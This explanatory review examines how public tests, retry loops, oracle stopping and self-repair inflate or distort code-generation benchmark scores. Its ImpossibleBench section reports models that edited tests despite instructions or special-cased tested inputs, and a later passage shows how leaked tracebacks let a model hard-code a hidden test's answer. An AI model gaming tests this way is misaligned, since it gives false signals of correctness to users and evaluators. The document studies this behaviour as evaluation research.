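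DryRUN, the researchers' own system, receives no examples and never runs code. The model drafts a plan, revises it twice and writes a program. It then goes through two rounds of inventing an input, working through the program line by line on that input, updating the plan and rewriting the program. It finishes with a general clean-up. The number of rounds is fixed, so stopping does not depend on test results.

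Silva and Perera used 80 LiveCodeBench problems from after March 2025 (18 easy, 25 medium and 37 hard). They ran every method three times with each of two models, both set to minimal reasoning. The table gives mean Pass@1 in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One program, examples in the prompt | 40.8 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 1.9 |
| One program, no examples | 46.3 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 0.7 |
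| CodeSIM | 64.2 ± 7.5 | 74.6 ± 1.9 |
| DryRUN | 67.5 ± 2.5 | 69.6 ± 3.1 |

Removing the examples from the prompt didn't lower the average for either model. This is decent evidence against a large benefit from examples, but the test is confounded because an LLM replaced them with a description of the input and output formats, such as "two space-separated integers". That description may help by showing what the arguments look like, which is how Austin and colleagues suspected the first assert helped. The differences are also small, since 2.5 points on 80 problems is two problems. On easy problems, gpt-5-mini did worse without examples, scoring 75.9 percent against 83.3 percent with them.

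Each of the two full systems beat the other with one model, by about three problems in one case and four in the other. Silva and Perera conclude that public tests contribute much less than most researchers assume. The comparison can't really show this, because the systems also differ in how they plan, repair and polish.

DryRUN's own breakdown of its results on the 37 hard problems with gpt-5-mini suggests that most of the gain came from planning. A single program solved 27.9 percent. A basic plan raised this to 43.2 percent, and two revisions of the plan raised it to 48.6 percent. The two rounds of tracing invented inputs added 0.9 points, or one extra success in 111 attempts, and the final clean-up brought the score to 53.2 percent.

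With a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeSIM solved 13 of the 18 easy problems and DryRUN solved 6. The small model often failed to follow DryRUN's instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tests either, but it does show that the parity doesn't hold for every model.

To explain why CodeSIM didn't do better, Silva and Perera point to what they call the overconfidence gap, the share of problems on which a program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones. With both models, CodeSIM had the largest gap of any method on the hard problems. They take this as a sign that it overfits to simple examples.

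The gap is a share of all problems, however, so it grows whenever more programs pass. It equals the share of problems with a passing program multiplied by the chance that a passing program is wrong. Suppose that on every task a model has a 30 percent chance of writing a correct program and a 10 percent chance of writing a wrong one that passes the public tests. A loop draws new programs independently until one passes or it has made three tries:

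| | One try | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the public tests | 40% | 78% |
| Correct | 30% | 59% |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Chance that a passing program is correct | 75% | 75% |

The gap has doubled, yet a passing program is exactly as trustworthy as before, and the loop solves almost twice as many tasks. (False positives do limit what further retries can add, since the loop stops at the first one.)

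The hard-problem scores offer a partial check on whether this happened. With gpt-5-mini, CodeSIM solved 41.4 percent and DryRUN 53.2 percent. CodeSIM had fewer correct programs and more false positives, so its passing programs must have been correct less often than DryRUN's. The inference therefore holds here, at least for these averages over 37 problems. With gemini-3-flash, CodeSIM solved more than DryRUN, 57.7 percent against 49.6, so its gap could be up to 16 percent larger without its passing programs being less reliable. A single gpt-5-mini program written with the examples in the prompt solved 20.7 percent, so CodeSIM's gap with that model could be twice as large as the single program's without its passing programs being less reliable.

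Even a real fall in reliability wouldn't prove overfitting, because retries add passing programs mostly on harder tasks, where more of the passes may be false. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each try has a 90 percent chance of producing a correct program and no chance of a false positive. On the other half, each try has a 10 percent chance of a correct program and a 10 percent chance of a false positive. With one try per task, 91 percent of passing programs are correct. With ten independent tries, the share falls to 76 percent, even though the model never saw a test result and so couldn't have overfit to the tests. To detect overfitting, a researcher would have to compare passing programs from different methods on the same tasks.

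Silva and Perera ask whether benchmarks should drop public tests, but say their results aren't enough to decide.

### Public tests that repeat hidden ones or reject correct code

The public tests discussed so far have been weak but valid, and separate from the hidden ones. In the training half of APPS, they are sometimes neither valid nor separate. *Dr. Boot* ran the first reference solution for each problem on example tests that a script had extracted from the problem description. Only 61.26 percent of the solutions passed these tests, while 93.28 percent passed the hidden tests. The thesis labels both numbers pass@1, but no model wrote these programs, so the numbers measure how often the tests accept code that ought to be correct.

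The script often copied explanatory text into the expected output, so a failure doesn't always mean that the problem description contained a bad example. For a task about sorting part of a list, it recorded the expected output as 5 followed by a sentence explaining why the answer is 5, which a correct program would not print. A human contestant would have read the example correctly. But a loop that uses the extracted tests rejects a correct program, just as it would with a faulty example, and asks the model to fix it, and the model may break it.

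*Dr. Boot* also found that some example tests duplicate hidden ones. The two sets were identical in 89 of 1,951 problems, and the actual overlap is larger because many other pairs differ only in formatting. The APPS test split has more hidden tests and seemed less affected, though this is based only on a quick inspection.

One problem from the training half shows both faults. The task is to decide whether a string of brackets and asterisks is balanced. The model's program mostly looked at the first and last characters, so it would accept "(()", which isn't balanced. It returned the right answer for the example "()", but the badly extracted test rejected it. The only hidden test also used "()", so the program would have counted as correct.

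Overlap between public and hidden tests makes passing the public tests look like a better predictor of correctness than it is. If the hidden tests only repeat the public ones, a program that passes the public tests will also pass the hidden tests, even if it is wrong. The standard form of MBPP has no hidden tests, so the overconfidence gap would be zero no matter how many of the passing programs were wrong.

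### Code that fits the tests instead of the task

The lantern program contained an ordinary mistake that the tests missed. A model can also produce a false positive by fitting its code to the tests it has seen, as with the MBPP program that returned True for 383 and False for every other input.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tests contradict the task to measure how often models fit their code to the tests instead. In one version, they changed a single expected output, for example from 2 to 3, and left the description alone. They instructed the model to follow the description and to stop and report any flawed test. A correct program fails the altered test, so a pass means that the model fitted the test and ignored the task.

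GPT-5 passed 76 percent of such tasks built from SWE-bench, but only 2.9 percent of those built from LiveCodeBench. Some models mostly edited the tests, despite explicit instructions not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment measures what a model does when it can't pass the tests by solving the task. In an ordinary benchmark, the tests usually agree with the description, so a model can pass by solving the task. These rates therefore don't estimate how many ordinary passes are false.

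On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92 percent under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one. On the original tasks, the prompt did not significantly affect scores. Two systems could therefore have the same Pass@1 but differ greatly in their tendency to write code just to pass the tests.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero on the SWE-bench tasks, but it also lowered scores on the original versions of those tasks. Making the tests read-only kept those scores up and stopped models from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from writing special cases.

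Letting models resubmit after feedback on failed tests helped them solve more tasks but also increased test fitting. On average across the models, it raised the share of original SWE-bench tasks solved from 80 to 83 percent and the pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent. The visible tests in these experiments were also the scoring tests, so fitting code to them directly raised the score. When separate hidden tests determine the score, a program written around the public inputs will usually fail them, producing a false positive on the public tests rather than a higher Pass@1.

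## How much can a public-test stopping rule raise the score by itself?

Calling the same model again whenever its program fails a public test usually gives a higher Pass@1 than calling it once. Anyone who tests a new method inside such a retry loop needs to know how large this effect is before crediting the method with a gain.

### A formula for retrying

The system draws programs for a task until one passes the public tests, then submits that program. It gives up after $N$ failed attempts. Each program is correct with probability $p$, is a false positive (passes the public tests but is incorrect) with probability $f$, and otherwise fails a public test. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and that correct programs always pass the public tests.

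The system makes attempt $i$ only if the previous $i-1$ programs all failed, which happens with probability $(1-p-f)^{i-1}$. The chance that attempt $i$ takes place and produces a correct program is therefore $p(1-p-f)^{i-1}$. Adding this up over all $N$ attempts gives the chance that the submitted program is correct:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(1-p-f)^{i-1} = \frac{p\left(1-(1-p-f)^N\right)}{p+f}$$

A system that runs out of attempts has only wrong programs left to submit, so those cases add nothing.

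As $N$ grows, accuracy approaches but never exceeds $p/(p+f)$, the chance that a program that passes the public tests is correct.

### The same averages can hide very different gains

Suppose a single call solves 40 percent of a benchmark's tasks and produces a false positive on another 10 percent. Two quite different benchmarks fit that description. On a uniform benchmark, every task has $p = 0.40$ and $f = 0.10$. On a split benchmark, half the tasks are easy, with $p = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$, and the model can't solve the other half at all, with $p = 0$ and $f = 0.15$. The formula gives these accuracies:

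| Maximum attempts | Uniform benchmark | Split benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 47.1% |

Ten attempts double the score on the uniform benchmark but add only 7 points on the split one. A retry helps when the first program fails the public tests on a task the model can solve. On the split benchmark, 85 percent of the first programs that fail the public tests are for tasks the model never solves, where further attempts can only produce false positives (wrong programs that pass the public tests). After ten attempts, 80 percent of the tasks the model never solves have ended in a false positive.

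This is hard to detect from the public tests. After ten attempts, the loop has found a program that passes them for 99.9 percent of the uniform tasks and 90 percent of the split ones.

Variation between tasks can also increase the gain. If $p$ is 0.40 on every task, and $f$ is 0 on half of them and 0.20 on the rest, ten attempts reach 83.0 percent, slightly more than on the uniform benchmark. So the averages of $p$ and $f$ don't determine how much retrying will help.

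A retry baseline measures how much the stopping rule raises the score by itself. It draws new programs from the unmodified model under the same stopping rule and budget. If a new method scores 55 percent inside a ten-attempt loop and a single call scores 40 percent, the reported gain is 15 points. The method would beat plain retrying by 8 points on the split benchmark but trail it by 25 points on the uniform benchmark, and the reported gain would not show that shortfall.

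The formula's assumptions can fail. A badly extracted public test can reject correct programs, and attempts that build on one another aren't independent. Some agents also don't stop at the first pass. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B in a simple agent program and found that the agent's own tests passed at some point in 60 percent of runs. The agent then ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42 percent of those runs' cost. In 80 to 87 percent of cases, it submitted the patch it already had. For an agent like this, the formula might describe accuracy fairly well but would badly understate the cost.

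### Codex with a thousand samples and three tests

In their 2021 Codex experiment on APPS, Chen and colleagues showed how large the effect could be by filtering 1,000 programs per problem with three public tests. If the draws are independent, submitting the first passing program has the same expected score as submitting a random passing one, so filtered Pass@1 is also the expected score of a stopping rule with $N = 1{,}000$.

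| APPS level | One program (raw Pass@1) | Any of 100 (raw Pass@100) | Any of 1,000 (raw Pass@1000) | One program that passes the public tests (filtered Pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 20.20% | 25.02% | 22.78% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.04% | 3.70% | 2.64% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 1.05% | 3.23% | 3.04% |

At every difficulty level, one submission chosen with the public tests scored higher than Pass@100. Three tests were enough to reach 91 percent of Pass@1000, the score a perfect selector would get, on introductory problems and 71 percent on interview problems.

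Part of the shortfall came from slow programs. On interview problems, also counting programs that gave no wrong answers but exceeded the time limit on some test would have raised the filtered score from 2.64 to 5.78 percent. The examples in a problem description are usually small, so a slow program can easily pass them.

Current models can't gain as much on these problems because they already solve most of them. Gemini-3-Flash solved 79 percent of a sample of APPS problems with one program per problem, so retries can add at most 21 points.

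### Simple retrying against three published agents

Kapoor and colleagues compared simple baselines on HumanEval with three agent systems that do more than retry. LDB steps through a failed program's execution to debug it, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches over alternative solutions.

The team used three baselines, all of which stop as soon as a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times at temperature 0. "Warming" also allows five attempts but raises the temperature from 0 on the first to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

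They ran every system five times on all 164 tasks. The table shows the GPT-4 results, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets, and the average cost per run.

| System | Mean accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
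| LATS | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

LDB beat a single call by 3.7 points, and warming beat it by 3.6. The 0.1-point difference between them is less than one task. The pattern was much the same with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from June 2023, which the team tested in case the newer models had seen HumanEval in training.

In this experiment, five plain attempts produced the same lead over a single call as LDB did, so LDB's lead was not evidence that its debugging helped. This doesn't prove that debugging and reflection are useless. A single call already solved about 147 of the 164 tasks, which left little room for a better method to improve the score. The systems also had different limits, with up to ten iterations for LDB, eight for LATS and two for Reflexion. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether debugging and reflection help, especially on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

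Escalation cost only $0.27 but solved 85.0 percent of the tasks, fewer than a single call to GPT-4 did. Although the sequence ends with GPT-4, the loop stops before calling it if Llama-3 8B writes a wrong program that passes the example tests.

### The ceiling on retrying with a weaker model

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model could match a strong one with unlimited retries. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to decide which accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from the weakest one so that fewer tasks would lack a passing program. They also ran a similar experiment on MBPP+ with 50 programs per task.

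On both benchmarks, the weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits the accuracy a model can reach by retrying until a program passes. If the share of a weaker model's passing programs that are correct is lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with one program, the weaker model can't match that accuracy, however many programs it draws. This was true of several of the models tested.

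Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less true understanding of the tasks. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the result, because the share of passing programs that are wrong depends on both the tests and how often the model is right.

Their measurements for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, supply real values for the formula. They call a task easy if the model solves it at least half the time. Easy tasks made up 58 percent of the benchmark. The model solved them 87 percent of the time on average, and the hard tasks 13 percent of the time. About a quarter of the model's wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests, so $f$ is about 0.03 on easy tasks and 0.22 on hard ones.

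With these values, a single program is correct 55.9 percent of the time, and ten attempts raise this to 71.4 percent. The ceiling is 71.6 percent, so further attempts would add at most 0.2 percentage points. Applying the average rates to every task would give 83.5 percent after ten attempts, which overstates the gain from retrying by nearly 80 percent. These figures are estimates, because tasks also vary within each group. A loop that stops on one to three public tests, instead of HumanEval's full set, would probably accept more wrong programs and have a lower ceiling.

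With the same numbers, false positives become more common in later attempts because the easy tasks leave the loop early. Hard tasks make up 42 percent of the benchmark at the start, 83 percent of the tasks that remain after one failure and 97 percent after two. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore rises from 16 percent on the first attempt to 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

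Pass@1 gives a wrong submission zero, the same as no submission, so under the formula an extra attempt can only help. A user may well prefer an admission of failure to a program with a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also scored the loop with a penalty for false positives. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they examined, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

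### Repairing a program or drawing a new one

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with generating the same total number of programs from scratch, because self-repair always involves at least one extra attempt. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems. The repairing model received the error message or a failing input, then generated an explanation of the fault and a new version of the program.

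The benefit of repair depended on how the system divided its budget between first drafts and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten initial APPS programs and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two initial programs and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. The team's explanation is that a varied set of first drafts is more likely to include one that is close to correct. The benefit also varied by difficulty. Compared with fresh sampling, repair raised GPT-3.5's pass rate only a little on APPS as a whole, but by up to 34 percent on competition problems.

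When the researchers replaced GPT-4's own explanations for 40 of its failing programs with ones from human programmers, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

In these experiments, the same tests triggered repair and scored the result. This is oracle stopping, and it eliminates false positives as measured by the score. Fresh sampling had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but neither pass rate shows what a loop with only public tests would achieve.

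Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison on newer models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder models on MBPP+ with up to eight retries. Arimbur allowed up to five programs per task on HumanEval. Both studies used the scoring tests to control the retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Study | One program | Fresh programs | Repair with feedback |
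|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Verma | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Verma | 59.8 | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Verma | 70.9 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arimbur | 67.1 | 79.9 | 76.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Arimbur | 75.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arimbur | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Arimbur | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Repair scores higher than a single program in every row, but higher than fresh programs in only two. For the smallest Qwen model, repair gained 12.2 points over a single program but finished 6.1 points behind resampling, which generates fresh programs without feedback on earlier failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair beat resampling, but resampling alone accounts for 8.0 of the 10.4 points that repair gained over a single program.

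Repair seems to work better with stronger models. Verma found that, across two model families, seeing a failed program was less of a disadvantage as the model's first attempts improved. But all of these models are far behind the current frontier, so applying the trend to frontier models would be a guess.

Training can also change whether repair beats independent sampling. *Dr. Boot* found that repair on MBPP rarely beat sampling twice as many programs, even with models trained to repair, though on APPS it came close and sometimes won. In *RLEF*, models trained with reinforcement learning on execution feedback did better with conversations of three, five or ten turns than with independent samples at the same total number of programs, and five turns worked best.

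At least one elaborate system has kept its lead on the harder tasks that Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. *EvoMAS* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to design teams of agents, and compares them on SWE-bench Verified with a single agent given a similar number of tokens. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a single agent solved 70.4 percent of the tasks in one run and 71.4 percent when called repeatedly in a loop, which used about eleven times as many tokens. *EvoMAS* reports a lead of 7.7 points at a matched budget.

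The loop may have been a weak control, though. With another model, looping left the score unchanged at 33.6 percent despite a similar increase in tokens, even though the evaluation was meant to count a success on any attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues, using a different agent on the same benchmark, found that five attempts solved far more tasks than one. The loop may have been producing near copies of the same patch. Using an LLM judge to choose the best of ten separate runs gave a higher score, 37.8 percent.

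### Why a retry baseline needs varied programs

A retry is useful only if it can produce a different program. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the model generates the same program each time, apart from differences due to rounding. While Verma was preparing the experiment, every retry returned a program byte-for-byte identical to the last, which would have made fresh sampling look worthless. Verma therefore kept the first attempt greedy and used temperature 0.8 for all retries in every condition.

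If every retry produces the same output, $N$ in the formula is 1, however many calls the system makes. Kapoor and colleagues' retry baseline ran at temperature 0 and gained 2.4 points only because GPT-4's output wasn't fully deterministic. Their warming baseline, which gradually raises the temperature over the retries, gained another 1.2 points.

Repair prompts can cause a milder version of the same problem. In Verma's experiments, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see that program, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it could not.

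A higher temperature can make each program less likely to be correct. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model was 0.2 for Pass@1 and 0.8 for Pass@100. Warming is sensible because it starts with the best single guess and adds variety only after that guess fails.

Both sides of a comparison should use the same settings. Arimbur ran repairs at temperature 0 and drew fresh samples at 0.8, so the differences in the table combine the effects of feedback and temperature, as Arimbur acknowledges. The wording of the prompt also matters, because a confusing control prompt could make the method under study look better than it is. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies programs that control robots, includes a control that repeats the retry prompt without feedback, with the same model, sampling settings and retry limit.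 The instruction originally mentioned a repair plan even when there was no feedback to base one on.

### Equal rounds, equal programs and equal tokens

"The same budget" can mean several things, and the number of rounds is the loosest measure. When Olausson and colleagues' system writes ten initial programs and repairs each once, it produces up to 20 programs in two rounds. It would have ten times as many chances as a system that writes one program per round.

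It is better to match methods by the number of programs they generate. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) recommends comparing every feedback design with blind resampling that uses an equal number of generations. Its review of earlier work finds no such comparison in two influential 2023 papers, Self-Refine and Self-Debugging. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* notes that Pass@k can treat a whole conversation as one sample, so ten three-turn conversations can contain 30 programs but count the same as ten single-turn samples. The paper therefore prefers AlphaCode's n@k, which fixes the total number of programs.

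Methods that generate the same number of programs can still use different amounts of computation. In one of Verma's conditions, the model had to diagnose each failure in prose before rewriting the program. With the 1.5B model, this used 345,000 output tokens, against 63,000 for fresh sampling under the same limit of eight retries, and it solved fewer tasks. These figures exclude the input, which is also longer for repair because the prompt includes the failed program and the test results. Olausson and colleagues repeated their experiments with a token budget and saw the same broad trends, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the system worked on one program at a time.

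Methods with the same attempt limit can also use different numbers of attempts, because a loop stops early when it succeeds. With a limit of ten attempts, the system in the earlier example would draw about 2.0 programs per task on the uniform benchmark and 3.3 on the split one. A fair comparison has to let both methods stop when they succeed. Arimbur reports that repair with Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 tokens and fresh sampling 231,000, and concludes that repair is more efficient. But the fresh-sampling figure covers all five programs for every task, including tasks that the first program solved.

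If about 17 percent of tasks fail on the first draw, as they did with greedy decoding, and 9 percent remain unsolved after five, a sampler that stopped at the first success would draw roughly 1.4 to 1.7 programs per task. It would use roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tokens, fewer than repair used, so repair would lose its apparent advantage in token use. Repair would still have solved more tasks.

Which budget to match depends on the question. Someone choosing a system to deploy probably cares about money or waiting time, and *Dr. Boot* points out that fresh programs have a speed advantage because a system can generate them all at once, while repairs have to wait for the first drafts. For a claim about what a method contributes, it is usually clearest to match the number of programs and also report the number of tokens.

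The choice of control also depends on the method. *MURPHY*, which trains models to use feedback, compares its trained model with the untrained base model in the same loop, with the same visible tests and iteration limit. The difference between their scores measures the effect of training but not the effect of the loop's feedback, since both models receive it. Measuring the effect of feedback would require a third system, which draws fresh programs from the trained model until one passes the visible tests.

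## What happens when the scoring tests also control the loop?

A loop that stops on public tests can submit a wrong program, because those tests can miss errors. Oracle stopping removes this risk by checking each program against the tests that will score it. The loop keeps the first program that passes and revises only programs that fail. In the second-largest task, a loop that stops on public tests submits `sorted(xs)[-2]` and gets no credit. A loop with oracle stopping also runs the program on [3, 3, 1], finds that it returns 3 instead of 1, and prompts the model for another program.

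### Why the score is closer to Pass@N than to Pass@1

Under oracle stopping, a task counts as solved if any of the $N$ attempts passes the scoring tests. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which is the task's Pass@N. The public-test formula gives the same result when $f$ is 0, because a program can't pass the loop's check and then fail the same tests at scoring.

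The table shows the results of both stopping rules on the uniform benchmark from the previous section, where $p$ is 0.40 on every task, and on the split one, where $p$ is 0.80 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest.

| Maximum attempts | Uniform, public tests | Uniform, oracle | Split, public tests | Split, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
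| 3 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 92.2% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 99.4% | 47.1% | 50.0% |

With ten attempts, the oracle loop scores 19.5 points higher than the public-test loop on the uniform benchmark and 2.9 points higher on the split one. A paper that compared a ten-round oracle loop with a single call could report a 59-point gain on the uniform benchmark even if its method had no effect.

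Oracle stopping also protects correct programs from bad revisions. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of tasks on its first try, and a revision fixes 15 percent of wrong programs but breaks 10 percent of correct ones. If the model revises every program once, it gains 6 points and loses 6, so the score stays at 60 percent. If an oracle sends only the wrong programs for revision, the same revision step raises the score to 66 percent.

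The score of an oracle loop therefore cannot fall from one round to the next. When a paper reports that such a loop improved every model, only the size of the improvement is informative, and it needs comparing with the improvement from plain retries under the same stopping rule.

### What a failed test can reveal

Information from the scoring tests can leak into a loop in two ways. The loop can stop based on their results, and the model can see their error messages. Either can happen without the other. For example, an evaluator could stop the loop when the code passes the scoring tests, but tell the model only to try again after a failure. An evaluator could also stop the loop when the code passes public tests, but show the model failures from the hidden scoring tests.

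How much a failed test reveals depends on what the evaluator reports. Suppose the hidden test for the second-largest task is `assert second_largest([3, 3, 1]) == 1`. If the evaluator forwards only the exception message, the model gets an empty string, because a bare `assert` has no message. But if the test runs from a file and the evaluator forwards the whole traceback, it normally includes the line that failed, which gives the model the hidden input and the right answer, though not its program's wrong answer.

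The model might use that line to fix the program so that duplicates count once. It could also pass this test without fixing the bug, by adding `if xs == [3, 3, 1]: return 1` to the top of the program.

A script of assertions stops at the first failure, so each round reveals at most one test. MBPP tasks have three tests, so four rounds of repair could reveal all of them. HumanEval tasks average 7.7 tests, of which four rounds could reveal about half. On a task with hundreds of tests, adding special cases for the revealed inputs would help little, but a revealed corner case could still lead the model to a fix it would otherwise have missed.

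### Five attempts judged by the scoring tests

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur used the scoring tests both to stop the loop and to produce its error messages. He tested seven models on HumanEval and MBPP Sanitized, a cleaned subset of 257 MBPP tasks. Each model first got only the function signature and docstring. If its program failed, it got the task again with that program and the error message, for up to four repair attempts.

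The last column of the table compares repair with five fresh programs, which Arimbur tried with four of the models.

| Model | HumanEval, first program | HumanEval, after four repairs | Gain | Gain on MBPP | Lead over five fresh programs on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 9.8 | 16.0 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 10.4 | 23.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 14.0 | 17.9 | +3.6 |
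| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 6.7 | 20.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 9.8 | 30.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 17.1 | 25.7 | not tested |

Arimbur concludes that self-repair universally improves results, with gains of 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval. But the stopping rule prevents any model's score from falling, so comparing repair with fresh programs is more useful. The same tests judge five fresh programs per task, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes. Against this baseline, repair ranges from 3.1 points worse (five fewer tasks solved) to 3.6 points better (six more).

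The weakest of the four models Arimbur tested did better with five fresh programs than with self-repair, which fits the finding by Olausson and colleagues that gains from repair can disappear once the comparison includes the compute it uses. Arimbur nevertheless presents the results as an update to earlier evidence that self-repair harms weaker models.

The leads are also about the size of the variation between runs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.9 percent after two repairs in the main experiment and 87.8 percent in a second run with the same repair prompt. The repairs were also generated at a lower temperature than the fresh programs, and Arimbur suggests that a fairer test might raise it.

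The best evidence for repair comes from a different prompt, which asked the model to work through what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. With this prompt and up to two repairs per task, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3 percent and Qwen3 32B reached 97.0 percent. These scores are 5.4 and 4.3 points above those for five fresh programs per task, although repair used at most three programs. The prompt for the fresh programs had no similar instruction to reason first, so some of the lead may be due to the reasoning and not the error messages.

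Some of the largest gains came after first attempts that failed for reasons unrelated to programming ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its response, which lowered its first score. Something similar happened when Arimbur turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode. Its first score on HumanEval fell from 87.8 to 75.0 percent and its gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but it finished lower than without reasoning, at 89.0 percent. On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving none to 16 percent, and Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. Recovering from formatting errors is useful, but it would be misleading to call all of this gain debugging.

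It is unclear how much of the scoring tests the models could read. The paper describes the feedback as an error type and traceback message, and notes that an assertion error gives minimal information about what the code computed incorrectly. That description fits an exception with no message, but it also fits one that prints the failed assertion, which would show the correct answer but not the program's output.

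If the messages did include the assertions, this could help explain why gains were larger on MBPP. Arimbur's first prompt left out the asserts that MBPP's standard prompt includes, so a failed assertion would have shown the model what the arguments look like. Models repaired about 63 percent of assertion errors on MBPP and 45 percent on HumanEval. Arimbur attributes the difference to MBPP's problems being shorter and their errors easier to diagnose, which may also be right.

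Arimbur acknowledges that both benchmarks are fairly easy, that single runs at temperature 0 rule out confidence intervals, and that the companies hosting the models may have served modified versions. Arimbur also warns, in the section on threats to validity, that a program can pass the tests and still contain bugs. That section doesn't discuss using the same tests to trigger repairs, supply error messages and score the result.

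### Did hidden tests control Reflexion?

Researchers disagree about which tests controlled the loop in Reflexion. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 91.0 percent of HumanEval when it reflected on its failures between attempts, compared with 80.1 percent when it wrote a single program. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) says that the system debugs with tests the model generated but "triggers the repair using hidden oracle tests". If that is right, some of the 11-point gain came from access to the hidden tests.

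The Reflexion paper gives a different account. The model writes its own tests from the task description, and the system discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six. The loop ends when a program passes all of them or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues argue that this makes the result eligible to count as Pass@1. They deny that status to AlphaCode, among other systems, on the ground that it relies on ground-truth tests. (They describe AlphaCode as evaluating programs on hidden tests, although it chose its submissions using only what a contestant would know.)

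The paper's results fit its account better than they fit the claim about hidden tests. On MBPP, Reflexion scored 77.1 percent and a single GPT-4 program scored 80.1 percent. If hidden tests had triggered the repairs, Reflexion would have kept every correct first program and could have scored lower only through chance differences between runs. The paper attributes the lower score to false positives. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3 percent failed the scoring tests, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

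Two smaller experiments support this. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, averaged 26 percent on HumanEval over eight trials, both with and without Reflexion. With an oracle, several extra attempts would probably have solved at least a few more tasks. The other experiment removed the self-written tests on 50 hard Rust problems, so the agent couldn't stop early. Accuracy fell from the single-program baseline of 60 percent to 52 percent, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to harmful edits. Stopping once a program passed the hidden tests would have protected correct programs from those edits.

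Reflexion also scored slightly below a single call on HumanEval in Kapoor and colleagues' later test. That would be surprising for a loop with an oracle, but the gap is small enough to be noise.

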